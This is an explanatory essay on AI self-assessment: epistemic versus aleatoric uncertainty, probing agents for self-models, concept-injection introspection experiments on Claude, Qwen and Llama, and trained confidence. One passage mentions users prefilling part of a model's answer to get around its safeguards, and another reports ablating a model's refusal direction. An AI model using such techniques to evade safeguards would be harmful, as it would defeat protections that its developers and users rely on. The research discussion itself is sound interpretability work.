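A single prediction of 50% looks the same whether it comes from long experience of a door that opens at random or from ignorance of a new one. Researchers therefore often train an ensemble, a set of models that learn the same task from different random starting points, and compare their predictions. The software toolkit *probly* (2026) uses ten networks in its benchmark.

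Suppose M models give a door the probabilities p₁, …, p_M of opening, and p̄ is the average. With H for entropy in bits, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the standard formula:

epistemic uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

H(p̄) is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The average uncertainty of the individual models counts as aleatoric, and the rest is epistemic. If two models both give 50%, the total and the average are both 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the averaged prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each model's own uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so the epistemic part is 0.92 bits. According to *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026), the epistemic part is large when the models disagree and vanishes when they agree.

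The epistemic part is also how much the agent would learn from one push about which model is right. Suppose the 99% model and the 1% model start with equal odds. If the door opens, the odds become 99 to 1, and the uncertainty about which model is right falls from 1 bit to 0.08. When both models give 50%, the agent learns nothing about them from the push.

An agent with a single model can do something similar by counting its successes and failures. If it starts by treating every possible rate of opening as equally likely, each rate serves as one model. After one success and one failure, the agent predicts 50%, and 0.16 of the 1 bit of total uncertainty is epistemic. After 100 of each, it still predicts 50%, but the epistemic part has fallen to 0.004 bits.

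For quantities such as a robot's speed or a door's angle, variance replaces entropy. The average of the models' own variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their mean predictions is the epistemic part. Two models that both predict an angle of 30 degrees with a variance of 101 have a total variance of 101, all of it aleatoric. If they predict 20 and 40 degrees, each with a variance of 1, the total is still 101, but 100 of it is epistemic.

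The entropy formula can miss disagreement. If one model gives 60% and the other 40%, they disagree about which outcome is more likely, yet the epistemic part is only 0.03 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg describe an alternative by Schweighofer and colleagues that compares the models in pairs. It gives 0.06 bits here, but it has no upper limit. It rises from 3.2 bits for 99% and 1% to 5.0 bits for 99.9% and 0.1%, although the disagreement has hardly changed.

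A more serious problem for self-assessment is that models can agree and all be wrong. For example, the door sticks whenever a lever two rooms back is down. If every model leaves out the lever, they will all predict roughly the door's average rate of sticking, and because they agree, the formula will classify the door as random. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention. They also cite Kirsch (2025), who found that disagreement among nominally independent models collapses as the models get larger. Low epistemic uncertainty therefore means that the agent's alternative models agree, but they may still be wrong.

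### A screen of random noise

An agent can't tell the random door from the new one by raw prediction error alone. Suppose each pixel of a screen on the maze wall turns black (0) or white (1) at random on every step. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every frame, however long the agent watches. An agent that guesses 0.5 the first time it pushes the new door also has a squared error of 0.25.

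The two errors look the same at first, but the error at the new door falls to zero as the agent learns, while the error at the screen never falls. An ensemble can tell them apart sooner if its members have watched the screen long enough to agree in their predictions about it but still disagree about the door. Without such a comparison, an agent that explores wherever its error is high may stay in front of the screen. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the same problem in active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label. If it chooses by total entropy, people spend time labeling inputs that are too noisy to learn from.

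Task reward can favour telling the two apart, but only if the agent has time to use what it learns. Suppose a side door opens on 60% of pushes, and a new door is equally likely to be one that always opens or one that always sticks. With one push left, the side door is the better choice, as it would be next to a random door. With ten pushes left, the agent should try the new door once and stay with it if it opens, which gives an average of

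0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 × 0.6 = 7.7

openings, compared with 6 from the side door. Trying the random door would still lose 0.1 openings per push. So an environment in which the agent meets many new doors and returns to them gives it a reason to separate its own ignorance from the world's randomness. If every door appears only once, the agent gains nothing from the distinction.

### Probing for a self

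The experiment on game-playing agents that Wu and Xiao cite is among the more direct attempts to find a self-model that nobody built in. In *Probing for consciousness in machines* (2025), Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues trained agents in rooms from the game NetHack. Each room was a 15-by-15 grid, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a staircase and lost 0.001 per step. Some rooms also contained monsters or hidden traps that teleported the agent. After training, they recorded 230,000 samples of each agent's activations and trained probes to predict its row and column from them.

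The first agents had no memory but saw the whole map. On the hardest map, which was dark and had both monsters and traps, probes on the early layers identified each coordinate correctly about 34% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. On a map with only traps, accuracy was below 9%. An agent that sees the whole map may just pass on what it sees, so the experimenters then gave agents a recurrent memory and a view of only 5 by 5 squares. They also excluded positions near the walls, where the view would have revealed the location. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 67% across maps and types of probe, with chance at 9.1%. With a view of 3 by 3 squares, it ranged from 28% to 60%, with chance at 7.7%.

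These agents must have worked out something about their position from earlier steps, which supports the claim that they formed a rudimentary world model. The evidence for a self-model is much weaker, because an agent's position is also a fact about the room, and a spectator looking down on the grid would know it too. The experimenters say that future work has to distinguish self-models from world models. They also leave to future work a test of whether altering the activations changes the agent's behaviour.

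A successful probe shows, in their words, that the information "or something correlated to it" is present. This qualification would matter a great deal for a probe of the agent's doubt. Each trap is invisible until the agent steps on it, and stepping on a trap moves the agent to a random free square. The agent's prediction of its next position can therefore fail because it does not yet know where a trap is or because its landing square is unpredictable. A probe trained to predict these failures could succeed by detecting that a known trap is nearby, which is information about the room rather than about the agent's doubt.

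A better target for the probe is the excess error, meaning the part of the error that a perfect model would avoid. If a door opens with probability p and the agent predicts q, the average cross-entropy loss in bits is

H(p) + p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and the other two make up the excess. An agent that gives 50% to either the random door or the new door loses 1 bit on average, but none of that loss is excess for the random door and all of it is for the new one. The experimenter built the maze and knows p, so they can compute the excess and train a probe on it. A network can have this information and still be unable to correct its predictions, because it can encode that it has little experience of a door without encoding in which direction its guess is wrong.

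### Faults and false alarms

Engineers already use world models to detect that something has gone wrong. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept agents' world models running after training. The agents used DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a world model and a policy together. At each step, the model predicted the next 16 observations, and they later averaged the absolute differences between the predicted and actual observations.

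In one test, gravity rose by 50% while a simulated figure was walking. The figure fell to its knees, and the error rose with each further fall. In another, the elbow of a simulated robot arm began to turn three times as far for the same command. The error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, and most of it was in the elbow. When the experimenters hit a real 600-gram drone with a broomstick, the error peaked clearly, then faded once the drone had steadied itself.

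The error rose for different reasons. After the change in gravity or the elbow fault, the model was wrong and would stay wrong until it learned more. The broomstick was a single outside event that gave the agent no information about how the drone flies. The drone's model also had a flaw from the start. The real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one, which left a lasting error in the predicted vertical speed. The size of the error did not distinguish these cases. When the robot arm picked up a ball while still working normally, the error peaked at about 1.5, which is higher than after the elbow fault.

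Domberg and Schildbach say that a prediction error does not measure safety directly and needs further interpretation. But they assume that a noticeable error means the policy is in an unfamiliar situation, because the world model and the policy learned from the same data. The noise screen is a counterexample, since an agent trained next to it would be thoroughly familiar with it and would still predict it badly.

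Hong's study of failing sensors shows that a signal of this kind can be far from an assessment of the model. Hong added a growing offset to the speed readings of four simulated robots after 300 of 1,000 steps. In each robot, detection went from almost never to almost always within a narrow range of drift rates. A larger world model made smaller errors, but the detection threshold hardly moved. The Doubt Index divides the rise in error by the usual fluctuation of that error, and both shrink together in a more accurate model. The index therefore measures whether the model is doing worse than usual, so a model that has been bad from the beginning does not set it off.

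Only the sensors were failing in this study; the world and the model had not changed. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the alarm could also come too late. At one intermediate drift rate, Hopper fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, before any detector had fired, because the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data. Hopper falls in about half its runs even with almost no drift, so the result concerns falls that the drift made happen sooner. It still shows a limit on what an agent can learn from its environment, since the agent gets no reward for noticing a fault after it can no longer act on it.

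Hong also found that no detector caught a drift that swung back and forth, and attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling out over each cycle. This explanation is doubtful because squared errors do not cancel. The detectors may have missed the swinging drift mainly because it was small. With a strength of ε, it never exceeds ε, while the growing drift reaches about 700ε by the end of a run.

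In both studies, the detector is the experimenter's tool and not part of the agent. The policies never received the error, and Domberg and Schildbach mention feeding it back to the agent only as future work. The error in their study did come from a model the agent had trained with, whereas the Doubt Index measures doubt about a model that Hong fitted separately, not the agent's own.

### Monkeys that decline a test

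Psychologists faced the same ambiguity when they studied whether animals know what they remember. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) showed each of two monkeys an image and, after a delay, tested whether it could pick the image out of a set. On two-thirds of trials, the monkey could first choose to take or decline the test. On the rest, the monkey had to take it. A correct answer earned a peanut and an error earned nothing. Declining always earned a food pellet, which was less attractive than a peanut.

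Declining was therefore a rewarded report. If a pellet is worth 60% as much as a peanut, a monkey should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 60%. The experiment didn't test unrewarded reports, but it is directly relevant to whether a report is about the agent's model or about the world.

Griffin reports in *Animals know more than we used to think*, a commentary on the experiment, that the monkeys nearly always took the test after 15 to 30 seconds and mostly or always declined it after two to four minutes. This alone is weak evidence, because a monkey could learn that peanuts are rare after long delays and decline on that basis, just as the maze agent could light its lamp at every rusty door. If the test is already in view, the animal may also learn that certain displays go with failure. Pigeons had succeeded only when they could see the test while choosing, but Hampton's monkeys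 had to choose before it appeared, which rules out cues in the display.

Comparing chosen tests with forced ones helps show whether a monkey declines because it has forgotten or just because a long time has passed. Suppose that, after a fixed delay, a monkey remembers the image on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses between two images. It will be right on 80% of forced tests. If it declines at random or based on the delay, it should also be right on 80% of the tests it chooses to take, but if it declines whenever it has forgotten, it should be right on all of them. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, recounts that Hampton's monkeys stayed accurate at long delays when they could decline. The delay was the same on chosen and forced tests, so the difference in accuracy probably came from something in the monkey.

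The objection about learned cues led to transfer tests. If a monkey has learned to decline certain pictures or delays, the habit should disappear when those cues do. Templer and Hampton (2011) tested memory this way in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness across multiple generalization tests*. In a thesis at Emory University, Brown trained monkeys to decline difficult perceptual tests and then gave them three new perceptual tasks. A later review, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, reports that such tests confirmed the original finding, and that monkeys also tended to decline when they had been given no image to remember. But a monkey that declines in that case may only be reacting to an odd trial, since it can see that the image is missing.

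Some results separate the two readings less well than others. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys saw a list of images and then judged which of two had come first. They were less accurate when the two had been close together in the list, and they declined those tests more often. They were also more accurate overall on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take. But an animal that avoids the harder pairs will score better overall even if it cannot tell a good memory from a bad one within pairs of equal difficulty. The images themselves don't show how far apart they were in the list, so the monkeys must have used memory in some way, but they may have judged how hard the pair was rather than how well they remembered it.

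Hampton (2019) concludes that some monkey metacognition "appears to be based on introspection of private mental states". But a monkey could also rely on its own hesitation, which an onlooker could see too. The best of these experiments still have an advantage over the maze, because they hold the outward task constant while the memory varies. In the maze, an unreliable prediction may always be due to a difficult door.

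### Same observations, different histories

An experimenter can train two artificial agents of the same design so that a chosen one will be wrong, then give both the same evidence. While the red agent trains, red doors open on 90% of pushes and blue doors on 10%. For the blue agent, the colours are reversed. Both then receive the same recorded walk through a maze in which every door is red and opens. Neither controls the walk, so their actions cannot lead them to different evidence.

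At each door, the red agent's squared error is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and the blue agent's is 0.81. During training, both had an average error of 0.09. After five doors, a running average that starts at 0.09 and moves a tenth of the way toward each new error will be 0.06 in the red agent and 0.38 in the blue agent. A signal that depends only on how the doors in the recording behave will be the same in both agents.

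Suppose the signal mixes the two, so that at any point in the recording

s = a·u + b·e

where u is how unpredictable the place is and e is the agent's recent error. If a and b are the same in both agents, subtracting one signal from the other gives

s_blue − s_red = b(e_blue − e_red)

and everything that belongs to the place drops out. In practice a and b will vary between training runs, and a lamp that emerged by chance may go dark when the agent is in doubt. The experimenter therefore needs many agents with each history, and has to establish on separate recordings which way each lamp works. A second recording in which every door is blue and opens provides a further check, because the red agent should now be the one in doubt.

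Both agents have equal experience of both colours, so a difference between them cannot be due to novelty. But neither has any reason for doubt before its first error, so this version cannot detect an agent that recognises its ignorance in advance. To test for that, one agent can train in the west wing and the other in the east wing, where the doors follow a different fixed rule. Both also train in front of the noise screen. The table shows how each kind of signal should behave when both agents see the same recording, provided that a signal about the world's randomness is accurate.

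| Signal | West doors | East doors | Noise screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world's randomness | Low in both agents | Low in both agents | High in both agents |
| The agent's own raw error | Higher in the east agent | Higher in the west agent | High in both agents |
| The limits of the agent's model | Higher in the east agent | Higher in the west agent | Low in both agents |

The wings show whether the signal depends on the agent's own predictions, and the screen shows whether the signal excludes noise that no model could predict. If the difference between the agents appears as soon as a door comes into view, it cannot come from errors made during the recording. It may still be a simple response to unfamiliar walls, so the version with coloured doors is also needed.

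The same design works for a probe. The experimenter trains two probes on the west agent's activations, one to predict the west agent's errors and the other to predict the east agent's. If both do equally well, the activations probably describe the doors. If the probe for the west agent's errors does better, the network carries information about its own performance that someone with only the recording would lack. This is the same modest form of privileged access that the lamp agent had.

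Even if the signals differ exactly as the errors do, they may not reflect the agent's doubt about its own model. An agent can judge how random a place is only from its own experience. After a run of failures, the east agent may wrongly conclude that the west doors are random, and this belief would follow its errors just as closely as doubt about its own model would. Its next choice can help distinguish the two. An experimenter could give it ten pushes to use on a side door that opens 60% of the time or a west door whose rule it could learn from a single push. The agent should take the side door if it believes the west door opens at random half the time, but use one push to learn the west door's rule if it attributes the failures to its own model.

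## Does it matter whether the signal was installed?

Suppose two maze agents both light their lamps after four failed predictions in ten. One learned to do this from task reward, because a partner was watching the lamp. A designer taught the other with a loss that compared the lamp with the agent's errors. If training left both networks with identical weights, their lamps would light in the same situations, and no experiment on the agents could tell them apart. Anyone who says that one agent knows something about itself while the other only imitates such knowledge would have to base that claim entirely on how the agents were trained.

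It is hard to argue that a signal doesn't count as self-knowledge because training installed it. Pilots learn in pressure chambers to recognise their own early signs of oxygen shortage, and what they learn is still real knowledge of their own state. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, defines introspection by whether a report is accurate and how it depends on the state it describes, and a trained ability can meet that definition too. Some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends partly on what past selection favoured it for. On that view, a signal that a loss shaped to track errors would have a better claim to represent them than one that came to track them as a by-product.

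How the signal arose still matters as evidence. Training strengthens anything in the network that lowers the loss, including a rule that lights the lamp at rusty doors. If a designer trains the lamp and it then does well in the same maze, we learn little about how it works from the good score, because training could have produced that score whether the lamp tracks doubt or only rust. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) leaves out fine-tuned models for a similar reason, because fine-tuning may install a new mechanism for the task instead of developing a general ability to introspect. The worry is reasonable, but a lamp that emerged without this training could also have learned to light at rusty doors, since task reward favors predicting which doors stick.

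Most of the evidence here comes from language models, because experimenters can compare trained and untrained self-assessment in them. However, language models do not allow a clean test of whether self-assessment emerges without training, because they can copy reports of thoughts and doubts from their pretraining text. "Untrained" therefore means only that nobody trained the model on the task in question. The experiments also concern planted concepts or confidence in an answer, and none involves an agent whose world model sometimes fails.

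### Planting a thought

Lindsey dealt with the problem of plausible but empty self-reports by creating the state that the model had to report. To get a pattern for the concept "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average over other words. He then added the result, v, to the activations at one layer while the model was doing something else:

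h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation and α sets the strength. The prompt explained that an experimenter might inject a thought, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. The text was the same with and without the injection, so a difference in the first words of the answer had to come from the activations.

Lindsey tested nine production versions of Anthropic's Claude with 50 words. Opus 4.1, the newest, noticed and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected something before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about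 3%. Injections also did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

Nobody had injected concepts into these models during training, so Lindsey concludes the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. He suggests it may detect activations that are unusual for their context. If so, it is the closest thing language models have to an emergent self-assessment signal.

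In another of his experiments, which is closer to prediction error, he put an out-of-place word into the model's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually said it was an accident. But if he had injected the concept of that word into the activations before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 more often accepted it as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. The model seems to compare the word with a stored trace of what it had been about to say, much as Wu and Xiao's agents compared the echo with their intended message.

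This comparison is useful because users sometimes write part of a model's answer to get around its safeguards, and developers train models to resist this. Training may therefore have rewarded models for noticing a planted word because it helped them resist, and some of the training may have targeted noticing fairly directly.

### Something is wrong, but what?

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama claimed to detect one in 4% to 32% and named the right concept in 1% to 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but with only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true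 false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. When the experimenters made the model say the injected word earlier in the conversation, correct naming rose by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then find the concept by other means, or make one up. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

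A signal of doubt would only require detecting that the model is failing. The maze agent's lamp can be useful if it shows this, even if nothing in the network represents what is wrong with the model.

However, the false-alarm rates make Qwen's detection look more specific than it is. At many layers, an injection made Qwen about as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the best layers, with the strongest injection, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injected thought itself, so some of the effect remains. But part of what looks like detection is a tendency to say yes to strange questions when the activations are disturbed, which controls without an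 injection cannot reveal.

### Is it only anomaly detection?

Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B, which had detected real injections, also classified these prompts as injected thoughts when its only other option was "no change". With a third option for manipulated text, it performed near chance. Gemma-3-27B, which had also detected real injections, mostly answered that nothing had happened when given the three options. Singh and colleagues argue that the models may be recognising odd situations in general rather than changes to their internal states.

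A prompt also changes the activations, so a model that reports a disturbance in both cases is wrong about the cause but may be right about its state. The cause still matters for an agent that has to judge its world model, as it did with the random door and the new one.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments by Ji-An and colleagues and found that the results, which look like evidence of access to internal states, can be explained without it. In these experiments, a language model sees sentences with labels computed from its own activations along a chosen internal direction, and has to predict the label of a new sentence. In one version of the task, a simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before any processing, did about as well as the model. In another, Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels used to define the direction, so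 that the resulting labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The models then did little better than if they had always guessed the more common label. These findings don't rule out access to internal states, since learning an arbitrary direction from a few examples may be too hard even for a system that can monitor states it has more use for.

Singh and colleagues also think privileged access is not enough. A model that classifies the mood of a film review uses its own hidden states, as every computation in the network does, and nobody calls this introspection. They want evidence of a second-order process, one whose input represents another computation in the same system and which can fail separately from that computation. Emergent signals have no advantage under this standard. In Phua's agents, confidence could fail separately from the task because Phua had built them that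 way.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task designed to meet some of these objections. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The experimenters inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must give the affected word's label or answer "none". They score only the first piece of text the model produces, so it can't use its own output as a clue. A general tendency to say yes doesn't help it choose among ten labels.

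| Model | Right position, injected trials | "None", unaltered trials |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |

These figures are averages over six sets of labels, and a uniform guess among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The averages overstate how well the models can locate an arbitrary concept, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Llama's false alarms depended heavily on the labels. With digits in random order, it correctly answered "none" on only 13% of unaltered trials. Still, random disturbances of the same size produced less than 10% accuracy, so the models were not simply reacting to how much the activations had changed.

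Zou and colleagues then traced the report through the network's attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. They found 32 heads in each model, 3% to 4% of the total, that influenced whether the model reported a position at all. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from an unaltered run suppressed reports, and a similar replacement in the other direction produced reports when nobody had injected anything. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the experimenters pointed these later heads at a different word, that word became the most common answer in all three models, although the effect was weaker in Gemma.

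This establishes a causal path from the altered state to the report, but Singh and colleagues could still be right, because the path could be part of an anomaly detector. Zou and colleagues accept this but say it doesn't matter. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change through an internal route and isn't just a direct translation of the change into words. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to define introspective access.

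### What later training contributes

Even if no one trained a model to detect injections, something must have produced the ability. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage at which it appears in OLMo-3.1-32B, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. After pretraining, the model often claimed to detect an injection, whether or not there was one. Supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, did not help. The ability appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

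Macar and colleagues trained the supervised model further in several ways to find out which part of DPO was responsible. The table shows how often a model claimed to detect an injection when there was one, minus how often it did so when there was none. Zero therefore means the claims carry no information about whether there was an injection.

| Further training | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|
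| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |

The ability depended on the contrast between better and worse answers, not on their subject. It remained when the experimenters left out any one subject area, and training on any single area produced it to some extent. So detection came from training that did not target it, which fits the definition of an emergent signal. Only some kinds of training produced it, though, and the experiment does not explain why comparing answers should help a model report on its activations.

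In Gemma3-27B, later training also seems to suppress the reports. The model detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues suspected that it had learned to deny having thoughts when it learned to refuse requests. When they removed the direction in its activations that produces refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They also trained a single bias vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the activations on every trial. It raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts not used to train the vector, without increasing false alarms.

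The bias vector is the same whether or not there is an injection, so it can't contain any information about the current trial. The rest of the network must supply the evidence, and the vector makes the network better at turning that evidence into a report. In this case "installed or emergent?" has no single answer, because the experimenters trained the reporting and the detection was already there. (The models that admitted more failures when given a blank line in which to do so may be similar.)

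More direct training gives even better results. Singh and colleagues cite Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to notice injections and reached 95.5% detection with no false alarms. We can't tell from the detection rate alone whether the training strengthened a mechanism like the one in Gemma or built a new one.

### Confidence that nobody trained

Doubt about an answer arises in ordinary use, whereas an injected concept is an artificial disturbance. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models act on such doubt, borrowing from experiments in which monkeys could decline a test. In his Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's correct answers. It sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The model never has to state its confidence, so copying the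 way people talk about doubt doesn't help.

A model that knows its limits should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared models' decisions to pass or answer with their answers on an earlier test, and controlled for surface cues such as the question's topic, its length and how hard people had rated it. The remaining correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets, so it explained at most about 9% of the variation. Newer models generally did better.

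A model can be wrong without being unsure. Where possible, Ackerman also measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the possible answers, and this correlated with its choices at up to nearly 0.5. The models may therefore use an internal signal of uncertainty that only moderately predicts whether they are right. Several OpenAI models did not always use it well and kept answering even when a teammate would have done better, which Ackerman suspects is a result of later training.

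In the Second Chance Game, a model had to answer a question again after being told that its earlier answer, which it could not see, was wrong. A model that can anticipate what it would have said can avoid repeating it. Some GPT models changed their answers more often when told the earlier answer was wrong than when told it had been lost, and none of the other explanations Ackerman tested accounted for this. The effect was modest, and performance on this game did not correlate with performance at delegating.

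None of this shows that the signal is about the individual model. Ackerman removed cues that a reader could see in a question, but the signal could still reflect how hard the question is for language models in general. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* tests this by comparing 20 models on six benchmarks. If confidence were specific to the model, the more confident of two models should be more likely to get a question right. The correlation between differences in confidence and in performance was only 0.04 on general knowledge questions, and it disappeared for pairs of models that were about equally good.

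The average confidence of all the models also usually predicted a model's success better than its own confidence did. On the scale that Phua used, where 0.5 is chance, GPT-4o's confidence scored 0.63 at predicting its success on mathematics problems, and the average scored 0.74. The model's own confidence was the better predictor in only one of seven such comparisons, by 0.002.

Mathematics was an apparent exception, because differences in confidence predicted differences in performance even for equally good models. But when the models trained to reason were asked whether they could solve a problem, they often worked through it and then reported how the attempt had gone. This can be useful, but it isn't evidence that they have a standing estimate of their own reliability.

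### Confidence that somebody trained

Training can make a model's estimates of its own accuracy much better. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tested ten open models on multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, each model stated in words how likely it was to answer correctly, and these estimates correlated at 0.04 with its actual accuracy. Training each model to predict its accuracy raised the correlation to 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

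The first figure comes from numbers that the models wrote, and the second from a linear output that the experimenters attached to the network and trained along with it, so part of the increase may reflect a better way of reading out the estimate. A fairer baseline would train the same output on the unchanged network, which could already contain much of the information. After training, the network could no longer answer the questions, and it had learned to predict the original model's accuracy rather than its own.

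What the trained confidence tracked is more interesting than how well it did. Yax and colleagues distinguish accuracy, which is the probability that a model gives to the correct option, from output consistency, which measures how concentrated its probabilities are on any option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's answers and M the number of options. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88. If its favourite is wrong, its accuracy on that question is 0.01.

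On arithmetic questions that closely resembled its training questions, one Qwen model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical topics it had not trained on, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was highly confident about many questions that it reliably got wrong. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when they were tested on science or medicine. In general, the further a question was from anything in the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

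Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own current state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, because the model has seen how it performs on certain topics, as an outside observer might have. Training with accuracy as the only target therefore produced both something like self-knowledge and something like the rule about rusty doors. The part that carried over to unfamiliar questions was consistency tracking, which the target had not specified. This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that a trained signal can only imitate.

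It may also help explain a result from *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, which reports that stated confidence improved across ten tasks after training on a single dataset. The method rewards stated confidence mainly for matching the model's intrinsic confidence, which is estimated from how consistently the model answers when asked repeatedly. If consistency is the signal that transfers most easily, this target should transfer well, but the model would still be confident in its consistent mistakes.

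### Tests that apply whatever the origin

An experimenter could test whether the two agents' lamps carry self-knowledge without knowing how the agents learned, for example by intervening on the state each lamp is supposed to report. If the experimenter replaces an agent's stored record of failures with a record of successes and leaves the doors unchanged, the lamp should go dark. Concept injection and the changes to attention heads are interventions of this kind, while Ackerman's and Yax's results are correlations. The intervention has to be specific, because a lamp that responds to rust will also go dark if the experimenter erases the network's representation of rust.

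Another way is to test whether the agent predicts itself better than an outside predictor does. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict, without reasoning aloud, things like the fifth word of their own answer or what they would decide in an ethical dilemma after thinking it over. Nobody had trained them for this, and on average they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02). But the other models had not studied the behaviour they were predicting.

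Binder and colleagues, whose work Lindsey describes, gave the outsider that advantage. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour, and the model predicting itself still did better. Trained self-prediction has therefore passed a stricter test than untrained self-prediction. Song and colleagues object that models are better at predicting similar models, and that a model is most similar to itself. The fairest comparison for a lamp agent would be a twin with the same design and training examples but no access to the lamp agent's internal states.

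The agent should also be able to recognise errors of a new kind. Suppose all its past failures involved stuck doors, and the floor now becomes slippery, so that a step forward sometimes carries it two squares. If the lamp is driven by a general record of failed predictions, it should light after a few slips. But it will stay dark if the agent has only learned which doors tend to stick, whether from a confidence loss or from task reward. The maze agent has an advantage over Yax's models, which had to judge an answer before giving it and got no feedback on the new questions, so they could not tell confident mistakes from confident knowledge. The maze agent finds out on the next step that it was wrong, provided the error reaches the part of the network that controls the lamp.
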